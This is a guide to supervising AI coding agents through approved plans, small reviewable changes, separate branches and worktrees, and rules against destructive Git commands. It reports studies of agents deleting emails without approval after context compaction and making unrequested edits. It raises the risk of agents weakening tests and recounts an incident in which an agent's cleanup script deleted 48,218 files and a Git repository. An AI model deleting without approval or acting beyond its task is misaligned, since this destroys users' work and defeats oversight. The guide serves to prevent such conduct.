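Suppose a web application imports a login library called `oldauth` in 40 files, and the team wants to move to `newauth`. After reading the code, the agent proposes this plan. A real plan would also give the path of every file.

> Goal: replace `oldauth` with `newauth` while letting existing users log in with their current passwords.
>
> Out of scope: the login page's design, the user table, upgrades of other packages.
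>
> Files read: all 40 that import `oldauth` (25 request handlers, 4 for login and password reset, 3 for configuration, 8 tests).
>
> 1. Write tests for login, logout, a wrong password and an expired session. They send web requests and import neither library. Changes: 1 new test file. Check: all tests pass.
> 2. Add an adapter that wraps the `oldauth` functions we use. Changes: 1 new file. Check: all tests pass.
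> 3. Make the 25 handlers import the adapter instead of `oldauth`, five at a time. Check: all tests pass after every five.
> 4. Do the same for the 4 login files and the 8 old tests. Check: all tests pass, and only the adapter and the 3 configuration files still import `oldauth`.
> 5. Install `newauth` and add a setting that selects the library, with `oldauth` as the default. Changes: adapter, 3 configuration files, package list. Check: all tests pass with either library.
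> 6. Make `newauth` the default on the staging server. Changes: 1 settings file. Check: all tests pass, and a sample of copied accounts can log in.
> 7. After the team has switched production to `newauth`, remove `oldauth` and the setting. Changes: the files from steps 5 and 6. Check: all tests pass, and a search for `oldauth` finds nothing.
>
> Risks: `newauth` may reject passwords that `oldauth` stored. Users may lose their sessions in the switch.
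>
> I will stop and replan if a step needs a file not listed for it, a test still fails after two attempts, or an existing account cannot log in. I will report the problem and wait before making further edits.
>
> No files have changed. I am waiting for approval of steps 1 and 2.

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving*, a template for long plans, recommends making additions first and removals afterwards, so that the tests keep passing. It also accepts an adapter beside the old code during a migration. If the agent instead swapped the package first and then repaired the 40 files, the tests would fail until it reached the last file, and nobody could tell a new mistake from unfinished work. Batches of five handlers also produce diffs that a colleague can read.

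Step 4 changes eight existing tests, and an agent could weaken a test while adapting it. The tests from step 1 guard against this because they don't depend on either library and the agent has no reason to edit them again.

At the approval point, the developer should search for `oldauth`, compare the results with the 40 files in the plan, and open a few of those files. Approving two steps at a time is only a written rule, but in Claude Code the developer can enforce the pause by putting the session back into plan mode after step 2.

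Now suppose that in step 6 an account from 2019 can't log in, because an early version of `oldauth` stored passwords in another format. The agent stops rather than convert the user table, because the plan excludes that table and the conversion might be irreversible. It reports that the team could keep the old password check for such accounts or ask their owners to reset their passwords. The developer chooses, and the agent writes a revised plan for approval. The agent couldn't have found this problem by reading the 40 files, because the evidence was in the data.

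*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a tool that replans for similar reasons: a test failure that reveals a deeper problem, a conflict between packages, or a change of scope. OpenAI's template instead instructs the agent to resolve ambiguities itself and continue to the next milestone without asking. This makes sense for runs of several hours but conflicts with a rule to stop, so a team that copies the template should replace those lines.

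### How experienced developers use plans

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers working with coding agents and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. Eleven of the 13 worked on new features, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote their own plans, two revised the agent's draft, and one asked the agent to polish a plan he had written.

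Two of the developers had plans of 70 and 71 steps, but neither ever had the agent carry out more than six steps at once. Across all 13, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer listed every step of a new feature and ended the prompt by asking for step 1 only.

The survey answers fit this division of labour. Twenty-eight respondents described agents as suitable for following well-defined plans, and two described them as unsuitable. For high-level planning, such as designing a whole project, 13 described them as suitable and 23 as unsuitable. Few respondents mentioned planning a single feature, but opinion there was more favourable, with six describing agents as suitable and three as unsuitable.

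Huang and colleagues recorded what developers did but did not compare it with alternatives. They recruited survey participants through AI-related projects on GitHub, and each observation lasted only 45 minutes. Newer models may also manage longer stretches of work than those of 2025. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers reported putting more effort into the plan so they could supervise less afterwards, and one described agents running for days without interruption. These are self-reports about cases that went well. For the login library, it would be reasonable to let the agent work through the 25 handlers on its own and to supervise the switch to `newauth` closely.

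### Experiments with and without a plan

The largest experiment is in *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models on real GitHub issues. The standard instructions contained a four-phase plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. In other settings, the researchers removed the plan, dropped or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

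Without the plan, all four models resolved fewer issues. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly followed a similar workflow even without it, and larger for the two DeepSeek models. Incomplete plans did more harm overall than no plan, although malformed tool calls caused part of the drop for DeepSeek-R1. Repeating the plan improved results for every model. The smaller effects are uncertain because three runs of the standard setting had statistically significant differences from one another.

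But this workflow was the same for every bug, and nobody approved it, so we can infer little from the result about a plan like the one for the login library.

*DCAS* (2026) tests something closer to a plan for a specific task. A small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, worked inside Claude Code on the same type of issue. The model solved 42.8% of the issues without a planning step, 49.2% with a plan from a larger Qwen model and 57.8% with a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of that gain may come from the stronger model's understanding of the bug, which the plan passes on. The results support using a strong model to plan for a weak one, but they don't show what a strong model gains from planning its own work.

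*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested an instruction to research, plan, implement and verify, using GPT-5.4 on 80 terminal tasks:

| Reasoning effort | Tasks gained and lost | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No change in accuracy | +56% |
| Medium | 8 gained, 4 lost | +6% |
| High | 5 gained, 2 lost | −7% |

The gains could easily be due to chance, since a sign test gives p-values of about 0.39 and 0.45. The extra cost at low effort is the clearest difference.

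A plan also adds text to the context, and extra text might change an agent's behaviour regardless of what it says. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) controlled for this by comparing real plans with sham ones, though in retail tasks rather than programming. Real plans raised verified success by 7.2 percentage points (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4), so a plan's content can matter.

These experiments measured solved tasks and cost, not damage, and an agent can solve its task while deleting a file that Git doesn't track. The claim that planning prevents accidents therefore rests on reasoning about cases such as the 2019 account.

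### How plans fail

An agent can write a convincing plan for files it has never read. Signs of this are paths that don't exist, steps that would suit any project, and words such as "probably" where the plan should name a function. The developer can confirm it in the session log, which shows the files the agent opened. If the plan covers 40 files and the agent opened six, the developer should send the plan back.

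An agent may depart from the plan after the developer approves it. Huang and colleagues observed 13 developers, eight of whom mentioned agents that did more than they had asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing packages. To check for this, the developer can run `git diff --name-only HEAD`, which lists the tracked files with uncommitted changes, and compare them with the files listed for the step. `git status` also shows new files. A script can make the same comparison before each commit. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents fill the context, which would explain why their reminders helped.

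Compaction replaces earlier turns in a long session with a summary, which may omit the plan or one of its stop conditions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested this with an agent that was cleaning up an email inbox and needed the user's approval before deleting anything. Before compaction, the agent never deleted anything without approval. Afterwards, it made unapproved deletions in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the requirement. Restating the requirement in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

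*Governance Decay* (2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule is the cause. Across seven models, agents never broke the rule while its full text was in the context, and broke it in 30% of runs after one compaction. With one model, GLM, the researchers also edited the summary by hand. The violation rate was 60% when they left the rule out and 0% when they put it back. There were also no violations in a long context that hadn't been compacted, so length alone didn't cause them.

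The pattern is weaker in real coding sessions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 constraints that users had given to coding agents. Summaries dropped 48 of them. When a constraint came up again, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped ones (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%), a difference that could be chance (p = 0.28). For Claude Opus 4.6, most violations happened before the first compaction. The controlled tests establish that compaction can erase a rule and that agents then break it, but they probably overstate how many violations in ordinary coding result from compaction.

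After approval, the agent saves the plan to a file and records its progress there, as OpenAI's template requires, so that a new session could continue from the file alone. Anthropic suggests committing the approved plan as `plan.md`. Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md at the project's root after compaction, so a line there can direct the agent back to the plan. Codex's `/goal` command keeps an objective of up to 4,000 characters attached to the session. If the agent repeats a finished step or asks about something the team has already decided, the developer should have it reread the file and state the current step before it continues.

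Few public projects seem to keep plan files. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 GitHub projects and found 85 plan files in ten of them, though it searched only tool-specific directories. Most of the files had only one commit, so nobody had updated them in the repository after adding them.

The last failure is a developer approving plans without reading them, which is probably happening if they approve a two-page plan within seconds or never send one back. In Claude Code, a developer can also approve a plan by accident, because Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode but approves the plan at the approval prompt. To leave without approving, they have to press Escape first. A plan that opens with one or two questions the developer must answer makes careless approval harder.

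### The case against heavy planning

Planning costs money and takes attention, and it can make the result worse. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs as requirements changed. It tested several prompts meant to improve code quality, including one that told the agent to plan first. On average, these prompts raised the cost of each stage by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points. The code started out cleaner but deteriorated just as fast. The averages cover all the prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of planning.

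A detailed plan can also commit an agent to a bad approach. Liu and colleagues found issues that agents solved only without the plan. The plan told the agents to reproduce the bug first, but they wrote a faulty test and then kept changing the patch to pass it.

A plan that reads well may give the person approving it false confidence. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared ratings of plan quality with success on simulated household tasks. For the planning agent it reports, which used DeepSeek-V4, the correlation was practically zero (−0.02 and −0.03 in two sets of runs). This result may not carry over to programming.

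These objections justify keeping plans short and skipping them for small tasks. They apply less to the login plan, because its protection doesn't depend on the agent predicting everything correctly. Each step has a check that can fail, and the developer sees the risky switch before it happens. The plan could still be shorter. Steps 1 to 4 only move existing code behind an adapter, so the agent can describe them exactly after reading the files. Steps 5 to 7 depend on how `newauth` behaves, so they need only one sentence each until the adapter is in place and the agent has tried the new library.

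## Keeping each change small enough to review

The plan for replacing the login library split the changes to 25 request handlers into groups of five so that a colleague could read each diff. Most tasks don't need such a plan, but an agent can still change several hundred lines in response to a one-sentence request. Developers write size rules to keep changes short enough that a person will read them.

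A reviewer can easily miss a fault in a large diff. A large change is also harder to undo in part. If a pull request combines a tax fix with a new export button and the button breaks, reverting the merge brings back the tax error. Faults in large changes also take longer to trace. The command `git bisect` finds the commit that introduced a fault by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining history, which takes about ten tests for a thousand commits. The developer must then find the faulty line within that commit, which takes much longer if the commit has 900 lines rather than 30.

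Research on human-written code supports a preference for small changes, although it mostly measures whether changes were accepted, not how many faults reviewers missed. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a finding that the people who merge contributions gave priority to small changes that were easy to integrate. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) cites similar studies, in which projects were more likely to merge localised, incremental changes than broad ones. Projects may merge small changes more often because reviewers understand them, or simply because such changes tend to solve easier problems.

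*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) comes closer to measuring how thoroughly people review. It covers pull requests from 224 organisations since early 2024. For pull requests without detectable AI use, the share with a formal review by another person stayed at about 80%. But human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over the period, on code written with and without AI. Cleaner code could also explain this decline, so it is only weak evidence that reviewers are reading less closely.

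### Four ways to set a limit

| Limit | Sample wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | "Keep each pull request under 300 added and removed lines." | A moved block counts as much as new logic |
| Files touched | "If the change needs more than five files, stop and ask." | A rename fails, and a rewritten 2,000-line file passes |
| One logical change per commit | "Do not combine a fix with refactoring in one commit." | Two reviewers may disagree about what counts as one change |
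| Nothing the task does not need | "Do not reformat, rename or reorganise code unless the task requires it." | Someone has to judge what the task requires |

Limits on the number of files and lines changed are easy to check, because `git diff --shortstat main...HEAD` counts both for the current branch since it left the main branch. A team can base the limits on the size of its past changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where, in April 2026, an average of 14% of a developer's pull requests changed 500 lines or more. A 500-line limit would have stopped about one in seven there, so it makes more sense as a point where the agent stops and asks than as an absolute ban.

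*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* notes that developers use commits both to save work and to group related changes. An agent that commits after every attempt may therefore produce a good diff but a history that breaks the rule of one logical change per commit. The rule only needs to apply to the commits the agent finally pushes. Many teams squash each pull request into a single commit when they merge it, in which case the whole pull request has to contain only one logical change.

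Of the four rules, only the scope rule in the last row directly removes unnecessary edits, because an agent can satisfy the others by spreading the same edits over more commits or pull requests. The scope rule also needs an exception for tasks that ask for a wider change. The sample instructions in Microsoft (2026) include a useful model: "Preserve the public JSON contract unless the task explicitly requests a breaking change."

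Three kinds of change produce many lines that nobody needs to read one by one. A program writes generated files from some other source, such as a description of an API. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, and upgrading one package can rewrite hundreds of its lines. A mechanical rename changes the same name wherever it occurs. (Git can recognise a file that only moved and count no changed lines, but renaming a function changes a line at every call.) The exceptions could read:

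> Do not count files in `generated/` or lock files towards the line limit. Change them only by running the project's own command, and give that command in the pull request description. Put a mechanical rename in a pull request with no other edits.

A few huge changes can distort any measure of size unless it excludes generated and third-party files. He et al. capped each pull request's size at the 99th percentile in part of their analysis because a handful containing such files would otherwise have dominated the totals.

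An exempt file still needs a check. A lock file can bring in a package that nobody requested, and an agent could put handwritten code in `generated/`, where the next run of the generator would erase it. The reviewer can run the generator again and use `git diff --exit-code` to see whether the result differs from the committed files. For a lock file, comparing the added packages with the task is usually enough.

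### A diff of 900 lines

Suppose the online shop shows the wrong total for orders that contain goods at two tax rates, and the developer asks the agent to fix it. The agent returns a single commit with 900 changed lines. The fix accounts for 120 of them, including tests and a new field in the description of the shop's API. Another 700 are client code generated from that description. In the remaining 80, the agent sorted imports, renamed variables and rewrote a function that formats prices, none of which the developer asked for.

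| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At most 300 lines, all files counted | Fails, mostly because of the generated code |
| At most 300 lines, generated files exempt | Passes with 200 lines, including the tidying |
| One logical change per commit | Fails, because the commit combines a fix with refactoring |
| Nothing the task does not need | Fails because of the 80 lines of tidying |

A strict limit on all 900 lines would reject the diff because of generated code that the project needs. Exempting that code solves this, but the tidying would then get through, and it makes up 40% of the handwritten lines and may be the riskiest part. If the rewritten price function rounds where the old one cut off extra digits, some invoices will change by a cent, and the reviewer has no reason to look for this in a tax fix.

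The agent should take out the tidying and list it in the pull request description, so the developer can ask for it separately. It can then split the remaining 820 lines into two commits. The first adds the new field to the API description, say five lines, and includes the 700 generated lines. The second contains the other 115 lines of the fix. This order lets the project build after each commit, because the existing code can ignore a new optional field. The reviewer reruns the generator to check the 700 lines and reads the other 120.

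Some of the tidying might be necessary. If the old price function can't handle two tax rates, rewriting it is part of the fix, and the agent should say so in the description. Requiring a one-line reason for each changed file makes these cases easier to settle and unrequested edits easier to spot, because a reason like "sorted the imports" doesn't explain why the tax fix needed that change.

### How agents' pull requests fare by size

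Researchers disagree about whether agents' pull requests are larger than those of human developers. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found them smaller and more localised. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that pull requests from both groups changed a median of three files, though those from agents changed somewhat more lines. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference in changed lines. A size rule therefore shouldn't be justified by assuming that agents' changes are unusually large.

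In the largest comparison of merged and unmerged pull requests from agents, size was only weakly related to whether a pull request was merged. Ehsani and colleagues analysed 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a dataset of agents' work on GitHub, in projects with more than 100 stars, which had merged 71.48% of them. The unmerged ones tended to change more lines and files, with effect sizes (Cliff's delta) of 0.17 for lines and 0.10 for files. If you picked one pull request from each group at random, the unmerged one would have more changed lines about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. The groups differed slightly more in failed automated checks, with an effect size of 0.24.

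The researchers also fitted a regression with several characteristics at once. They write that each extra line lowers the odds of a merge by about 1%, but this contradicts their coefficient of −2.8 × 10⁻⁶ per line, which implies that a thousand extra lines lower the odds by about 0.3%. Each failed check lowers the odds by about 15%. The line coefficient may understate the difference between a change of 50 lines and one of 500, because a few enormous pull requests can strongly influence a straight-line estimate.

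Even the small association doesn't establish that size caused the rejections. Harder tasks probably need more code and fail more often whatever the size of the diff. Acceptance also varied by type of task and by agent. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance work. Codex produced almost two thirds of the pull requests, and projects merged 82.59% of them, compared with 43.04% of Copilot's. If developers gave Codex smaller tasks, that alone could produce a link between size and acceptance. Isolating the effect of size would require an experiment that submits the same work whole to some reviewers and divided to others.

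*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) examined 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and found no significant association between the number of changed files or directories and whether a pull request was merged. Each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of a merge. A pull request may collect commits because its first version was wrong and the agent had to correct it, so squashing the commits wouldn't necessarily help.

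Ehsani and colleagues then examined why pull requests were rejected. Of the 562 rejected pull requests they could still open, 228 had received no engagement and 142 duplicated other work, the two most common patterns. Size was not a separate category, although one maintainer complained, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Another project closed a pull request because a larger one had combined all the related changes. The study did not connect rejections to the projects' instruction files, as Voria and colleagues point out, so it doesn't establish whether agents had ignored a size rule.

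Acceptance is also weak evidence that somebody has checked the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61.38% of agents' pull requests in popular AIDev repositories had no recorded review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Maintainers may have read some of these changes without recording it.

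Reviewers often find something to correct in agents' work. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that 54.9% of pull requests written with Claude Code needed no revision, close to the 58.5% for human-written ones. Bug fixes made up 47.7% of the revisions to agents' pull requests and documentation 29.0%. These figures don't measure the effect of change size, but they suggest that an unread diff from an agent may well contain a bug that review would have caught.

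A developer can influence the size of a change before the agent starts. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) found that well-scoped issues were more likely to lead to a merged pull request. This is another correlation, and well-scoped issues may be easier to begin with. Still, if a developer requests five unrelated improvements at once, a rule in the instruction file can at most make the agent deliver them separately.

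### Size rules in instruction files

Few projects in Zarzycki's census limit the size of changes in their rules on pull request descriptions, commit messages or code review. Of 1,345 instruction files with rules on pull request descriptions, 5.1% include a requirement about scope or size. Of 1,739 files with rules on commit messages, 6.3% include a rule of one logical change per commit. Of 401 files with rules on code review, 10.2% include directions on unrelated edits or splitting changes. Zarzycki took these figures from a model's labels without correcting them. They also leave out size rules that the model labeled as another subject, so the share of projects that limit size somewhere could be higher.

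Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, compared the size of agents' pull requests before and after a project added its first instruction file. They started with 15,549 pull requests from 148 AIDev projects and analysed size in the 99 projects that had at least five merged pull requests both before and after.

| Measure | Projects with an increase | Projects with a decrease |
|---|---|---|
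| Lines changed | 10.10% | 7.07% |
| Files changed | 8.08% | 5.05% |
| Merge rate, by at least a fifth | 27.7% | 26.35% |

The first two rows count only statistically significant shifts in size. At the researchers' 5% threshold, chance would produce about five such shifts in 99 projects, but they found 17 for lines and 13 for files. The size of changes therefore probably shifted in some projects, but not consistently downwards. In one project, asgardeo/thunder, the median rose from 308 changed lines to 2,931.5. Arabat and Sayagh treat larger changes as a sign that agents are taking on more complex work, but a team short of reviewers might see them as a problem.

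The third row gives relative changes in merge rate across all 148 projects. AutoGPT's rate rose from 42.85% to 65.30% after it added instruction files, while that of Azure's adx-mon fell from 75% to 35.35%. Some of these swings must be noise, since the study accepted projects with only five pull requests before and five after, where a single extra merge moves the rate by 20 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group without instruction files, so a new model, a different kind of task or a stricter maintainer could have changed the rates in the same months.

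Projects whose merge rate rose had longer instruction files (median 976 words) than projects whose rate fell (median 569 words). This doesn't show that adding text helps, because projects that write long files may also describe their tasks better. We also can't tell from these results whether a rule limiting the size of changes works, since they cover instruction files in general and few of those files seem to contain such a rule.

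### Twice as many pull requests

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The first three rows of the table cover the 564 developers active in at least three months and use January to April 2025 as the baseline.

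| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests of 10 lines or fewer | 31% | 22% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment in a human review | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

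The number of pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused all of this increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied a given developer's output by 1.46. The typical pull request also became larger, although a company that rewards the number of pull requests might expect developers to divide the same work into smaller pieces.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. After adjusting for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

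This caused no obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both measures miss faults not yet noticed and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see a smaller increase.

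Because the pull requests grew, this case does not show what happens when a team makes them smaller. Splitting a change may help the reviewer understand each part better and so find more faults, but it does not reduce the reviewer's work. A 600-line change divided into six parts still has 600 lines to read, and it needs five more descriptions, test runs and approvals. Removing the 80 lines of tidying from the tax fix does leave the reviewer with less to do.

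If agents produce changes faster than people can read them, the team also needs a limit on the queue:

> Before opening a pull request, list the open ones from this account. If three are already waiting for review, stop and report that the branch is ready.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how closely, and decide in advance which ones may merge without human review. The best candidates are probably changes that a script can reproduce exactly, such as regenerated files and mechanical renames. A small handwritten change may still need review, because ten lines can switch off a permission check.

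### When a size limit backfires

An agent can keep each pull request under a size limit but split the work in the wrong place. For example, it might add a required argument to a function in one pull request and update the function's 30 calls in the next. Both diffs are short, but the project does not build after the first merge, and `git bisect` has to skip that commit because nobody can test it.

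As in the login plan, the agent can first make the argument optional, then update the calls in batches, and make the argument required at the end. To get this order, the rule can require every commit to build and pass the tests on its own. In a scratch copy of the branch, `git rebase --exec "make test" main` runs the tests after each commit and stops at the first failure.

Tests may miss a similar problem with databases. During a deployment, the old and new versions of an application often run at the same time for a few minutes. If a small pull request renames a column, the old version will fail even though the new one passes every test. Microsoft's sample instructions therefore require database changes to work with the previous version of the application. Renaming a column then takes several steps, and the team has to deploy code that no longer uses the old column before removing that column.

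An agent may also leave out necessary work. With a limit of 300 lines and a fix of 280, the easiest way to comply is to skip the 60 lines of tests. Documentation and error handling are just as easy to drop. A team can exempt tests and documentation from the count, so that leaving them out gains nothing, and tell the agent what to do when the complete change is still too large:

> Do not leave out tests, error handling, documentation or updates to existing calls to meet the line limit. If the complete change exceeds the limit, stop and propose a split in which every part builds and passes the tests.

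The agent could also put several statements on one line, which makes the diff shorter but harder to read. Running the project's formatter before counting lines undoes most of the shortening.

The scope rule can fail in a similar way when an agent reads it too literally. If a task names one calculation with a rounding error and the next function contains the same error, the agent may fix only the first, but it should report the second and let the developer decide, since the two functions might round differently on purpose. But the task also includes any work needed to keep the rest of the program running. If the fix changes what a function returns, the agent has to update every caller that relies on the old result, even in files the developer never mentioned.

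## Keeping the agent off the main branch

Limits on the size of a pull request only help if the agent opens one. If it pushes straight to the main branch, its change reaches everyone who builds from that branch before anyone has read it. The usual safeguard is to have the agent work on its own branch and leave the merge to a person.

### The procedure, command by command

For the discount fix in the online shop, the procedure looks like this:

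```
git status --short
git fetch origin
git switch --no-track -c agent/discount-fix origin/main
# edit the file and run the tests
git add src/pricing.py
git commit -m "Apply the discount to orders of exactly 100 euros"
git push -u origin agent/discount-fix
gh pr create --base main --fill
```

The first command lists uncommitted changes and prints nothing if there are none. This check protects the developer's own work. Git carries uncommitted edits over to a new branch when it can, so a half-finished change could end up in the agent's commit. But an agent told only to "start from a clean state" could also get there by deleting whatever is in the way, so the rule should exclude that:

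> Run `git status --short` before the first edit. If it lists anything, stop and show me the list. Do not stash, reset, restore or delete those changes.

The next two commands start the branch from the server's current main branch, which leaves out any stray commits on the local one. Without the easily overlooked `--no-track` option, Git sets the remote main branch as the new branch's upstream. A plain `git push` then fails under Git's default settings, and the error message lists `git push origin HEAD:main` as one way to continue. An agent that runs that command pushes its own branch to main. If the developer has set `push.default` to `upstream`, a plain `git push` goes to main without an error.

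Adding the file by name avoids committing logs and other stray files that `git add -A` might include. The commit gives the agent a state it can return to, and the push puts a copy on another machine. The pull request lets a colleague see the diff and the test results before anything reaches main. An agent with the right access could merge the pull request with `gh pr merge` or set it to merge automatically, so a rule that leaves merging to a person should forbid both.

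### Separate working copies for parallel agents

Two agents in the same directory get in each other's way even if each has its own branch. When one switches branches, the files change under the other, and either may commit the other's edits. A worktree avoids this. It is a second working directory with its own files and branch, attached to the same repository:

```
git worktree add --no-track -b agent/discount-fix ../shop-discount origin/main
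```

According to Git's manual, this command by default refuses to check out a branch that another worktree has checked out, so two agents can't work on the same branch by accident. After the merge, `git worktree remove ../shop-discount` deletes the directory. If the directory contains modified or untracked files, Git refuses to delete it without `--force`. Ignored files don't count as untracked here, so a local database on the ignore list would be deleted without a warning.

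A worktree only postpones conflicts between tasks that edit the same code, because someone still has to merge both branches. Anthropic therefore recommends using parallel worktrees for tasks that touch different files, and doing tasks that share files one after another in a single session.

Claude Code creates a worktree itself when the developer starts it with `claude --worktree discount-fix`. The new branch starts from the remote's default branch. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps the session inside its worktree by blocking edits to files in the main checkout, commands that run in that directory, and Git commands redirected there. It does not track which files a shell command writes, so these checks don't stop an agent from overwriting a file in the main checkout with `cp`.

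Worktrees also share the repository's `.git` directory, which holds its history. An agent in one worktree can delete any branch that no worktree has checked out, and all worktrees use the same list of stashed changes. They may also share services, such as a database. A new worktree contains only tracked files, so it lacks the `.env` file where many projects keep local settings. Claude Code can copy such files automatically, but if the copied file contains a database address, every agent uses that database, and two agents testing different changes to its tables would break each other's work.

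### Why "never commit to main" leaves work exposed

An agent can obey the rule "never commit to main" and still lose hours of work. Suppose it starts with main checked out and edits twelve files over two hours without committing. A test then fails, the agent can't find the cause, and it runs `git reset --hard` to return to a working state. This discards all its edits to tracked files, along with any uncommitted ones the developer had made before the session.

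Git protects committed work far better than uncommitted work. *Pro Git*, the handbook on Git's own site, explains that users can almost always recover committed work, even from a deleted branch, but will probably never recover work they lost before committing it. A hard reset leaves the old commits, but not uncommitted edits, in a local log. They expire after 30 days by default, according to adamj.eu's *Git* (2024), a developer's article on safer resets.

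The rule should therefore tell the agent where to commit and how often:

> Commit to your own branch whenever the tests pass, and before any command that changes or removes many files. Never commit to `main`.

The agent can squash these commits before its final push if the team wants one logical change per commit. The commits don't protect ignored files, so the developer has to back those up some other way.

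### Git commands that defeat the purpose

An agent on its own branch can still destroy other people's work, or its own, with a handful of ordinary Git commands.

| Operation | What it can destroy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Force push (`git push --force`) | Commits on the server that the agent's copy doesn't contain | "Never force-push to a branch you did not create. On your own branch, ask first." |
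| Hard reset (`git reset --hard`) | Uncommitted changes, and untracked files that are in the way | "Use `git reset --keep`. If it refuses, stop and report." |
| Cleaning (`git clean -fd`) | Files Git does not track, and ignored files too with `-x` | "Run it with `-n` first and show me the list. Never use `-x`." |
| Rewriting shared history (`git rebase` or `git commit --amend` after a push) | The commits on which colleagues have based their work | "After a push, add new commits. Undo a pushed commit with `git revert`." |

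Git normally refuses a push that would drop commits from the server's branch, and a force push overrides that refusal. The option `--force-with-lease` is safer because, by default, it overwrites the branch only if the branch's last commit is still the one Git last fetched. Adam (2023), in *Git*, calls this protection weak, since a developer can fetch a colleague's new commit without looking at it. Some editors fetch in the background, which makes this more likely. Adam recommends adding `--force-if-includes`, which also requires the developer to have taken the latest remote commit into the local branch. A rule against force pushes should describe the effect as well as the option, because `git push origin +agent/discount-fix` forces a push without the word "force".

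Agents often have a legitimate reason to force-push. If someone asks for a branch to be "brought up to date with main", the agent may rebase it, which changes its commit hashes, and the server then rejects an ordinary push. An instruction to use `git merge origin/main` instead avoids the problem. A force push can also be necessary when a team requires signed commits on a branch. If someone pushes an unsigned commit to that branch, GitHub's *About protected branches* directs them to rewrite the commit with a signature and force-push it. The rule in the table therefore lets the agent force-push to its own branch after asking.

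A hard reset discards uncommitted edits to tracked files. According to Git's manual, it also deletes any untracked files in the way of writing tracked ones. With `--keep`, Git moves the branch to the chosen commit and preserves uncommitted edits, or stops if it would have to overwrite them, so this option is no substitute for a hard reset when the agent needs to discard a failed attempt. The agent can instead commit the attempt and start a new branch from the last good commit, which takes little effort and keeps the failed version available.

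`git clean` removes files that exist nowhere else. Git's manual suggests the `-x` option for deleting everything a build has produced, but it also deletes ignored settings files and local databases. A dry run with `-n` is useful only if it uses the same options as the real command.

Rules that name specific commands will always miss some. Wizard Zines, which publishes short illustrated guides for programmers, lists `git checkout BRANCH FILE` with `git reset --hard` and `git clean` among the commands that throw away uncommitted work, though few people would think of it as destructive. A general rule, such as "Do not run any command that discards uncommitted changes", covers such commands better than a longer list.

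### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files and much of the Git repository he would have used to restore them. He later deleted the post, so the details come from two news articles about it. Nobody appears to have confirmed them independently.

According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer wanted the agent to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. He told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the disk, and these pointed to the live files.

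The project's own script could not refresh the copy, so the agent wrote a cleanup script. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a safeguard in this script against deleting linked folders, but the safeguard did not cover folders nested below the links. The script followed the links into the original folders and deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, about 7,300 of which belonged to the old test copy. The developer had little chance of stopping it at that speed.

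The script also deleted the folders inside `.git` that hold Git's stored file contents, branches and logs. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not restore the files. The developer had no remote copy. He admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly and should have been working on branches.

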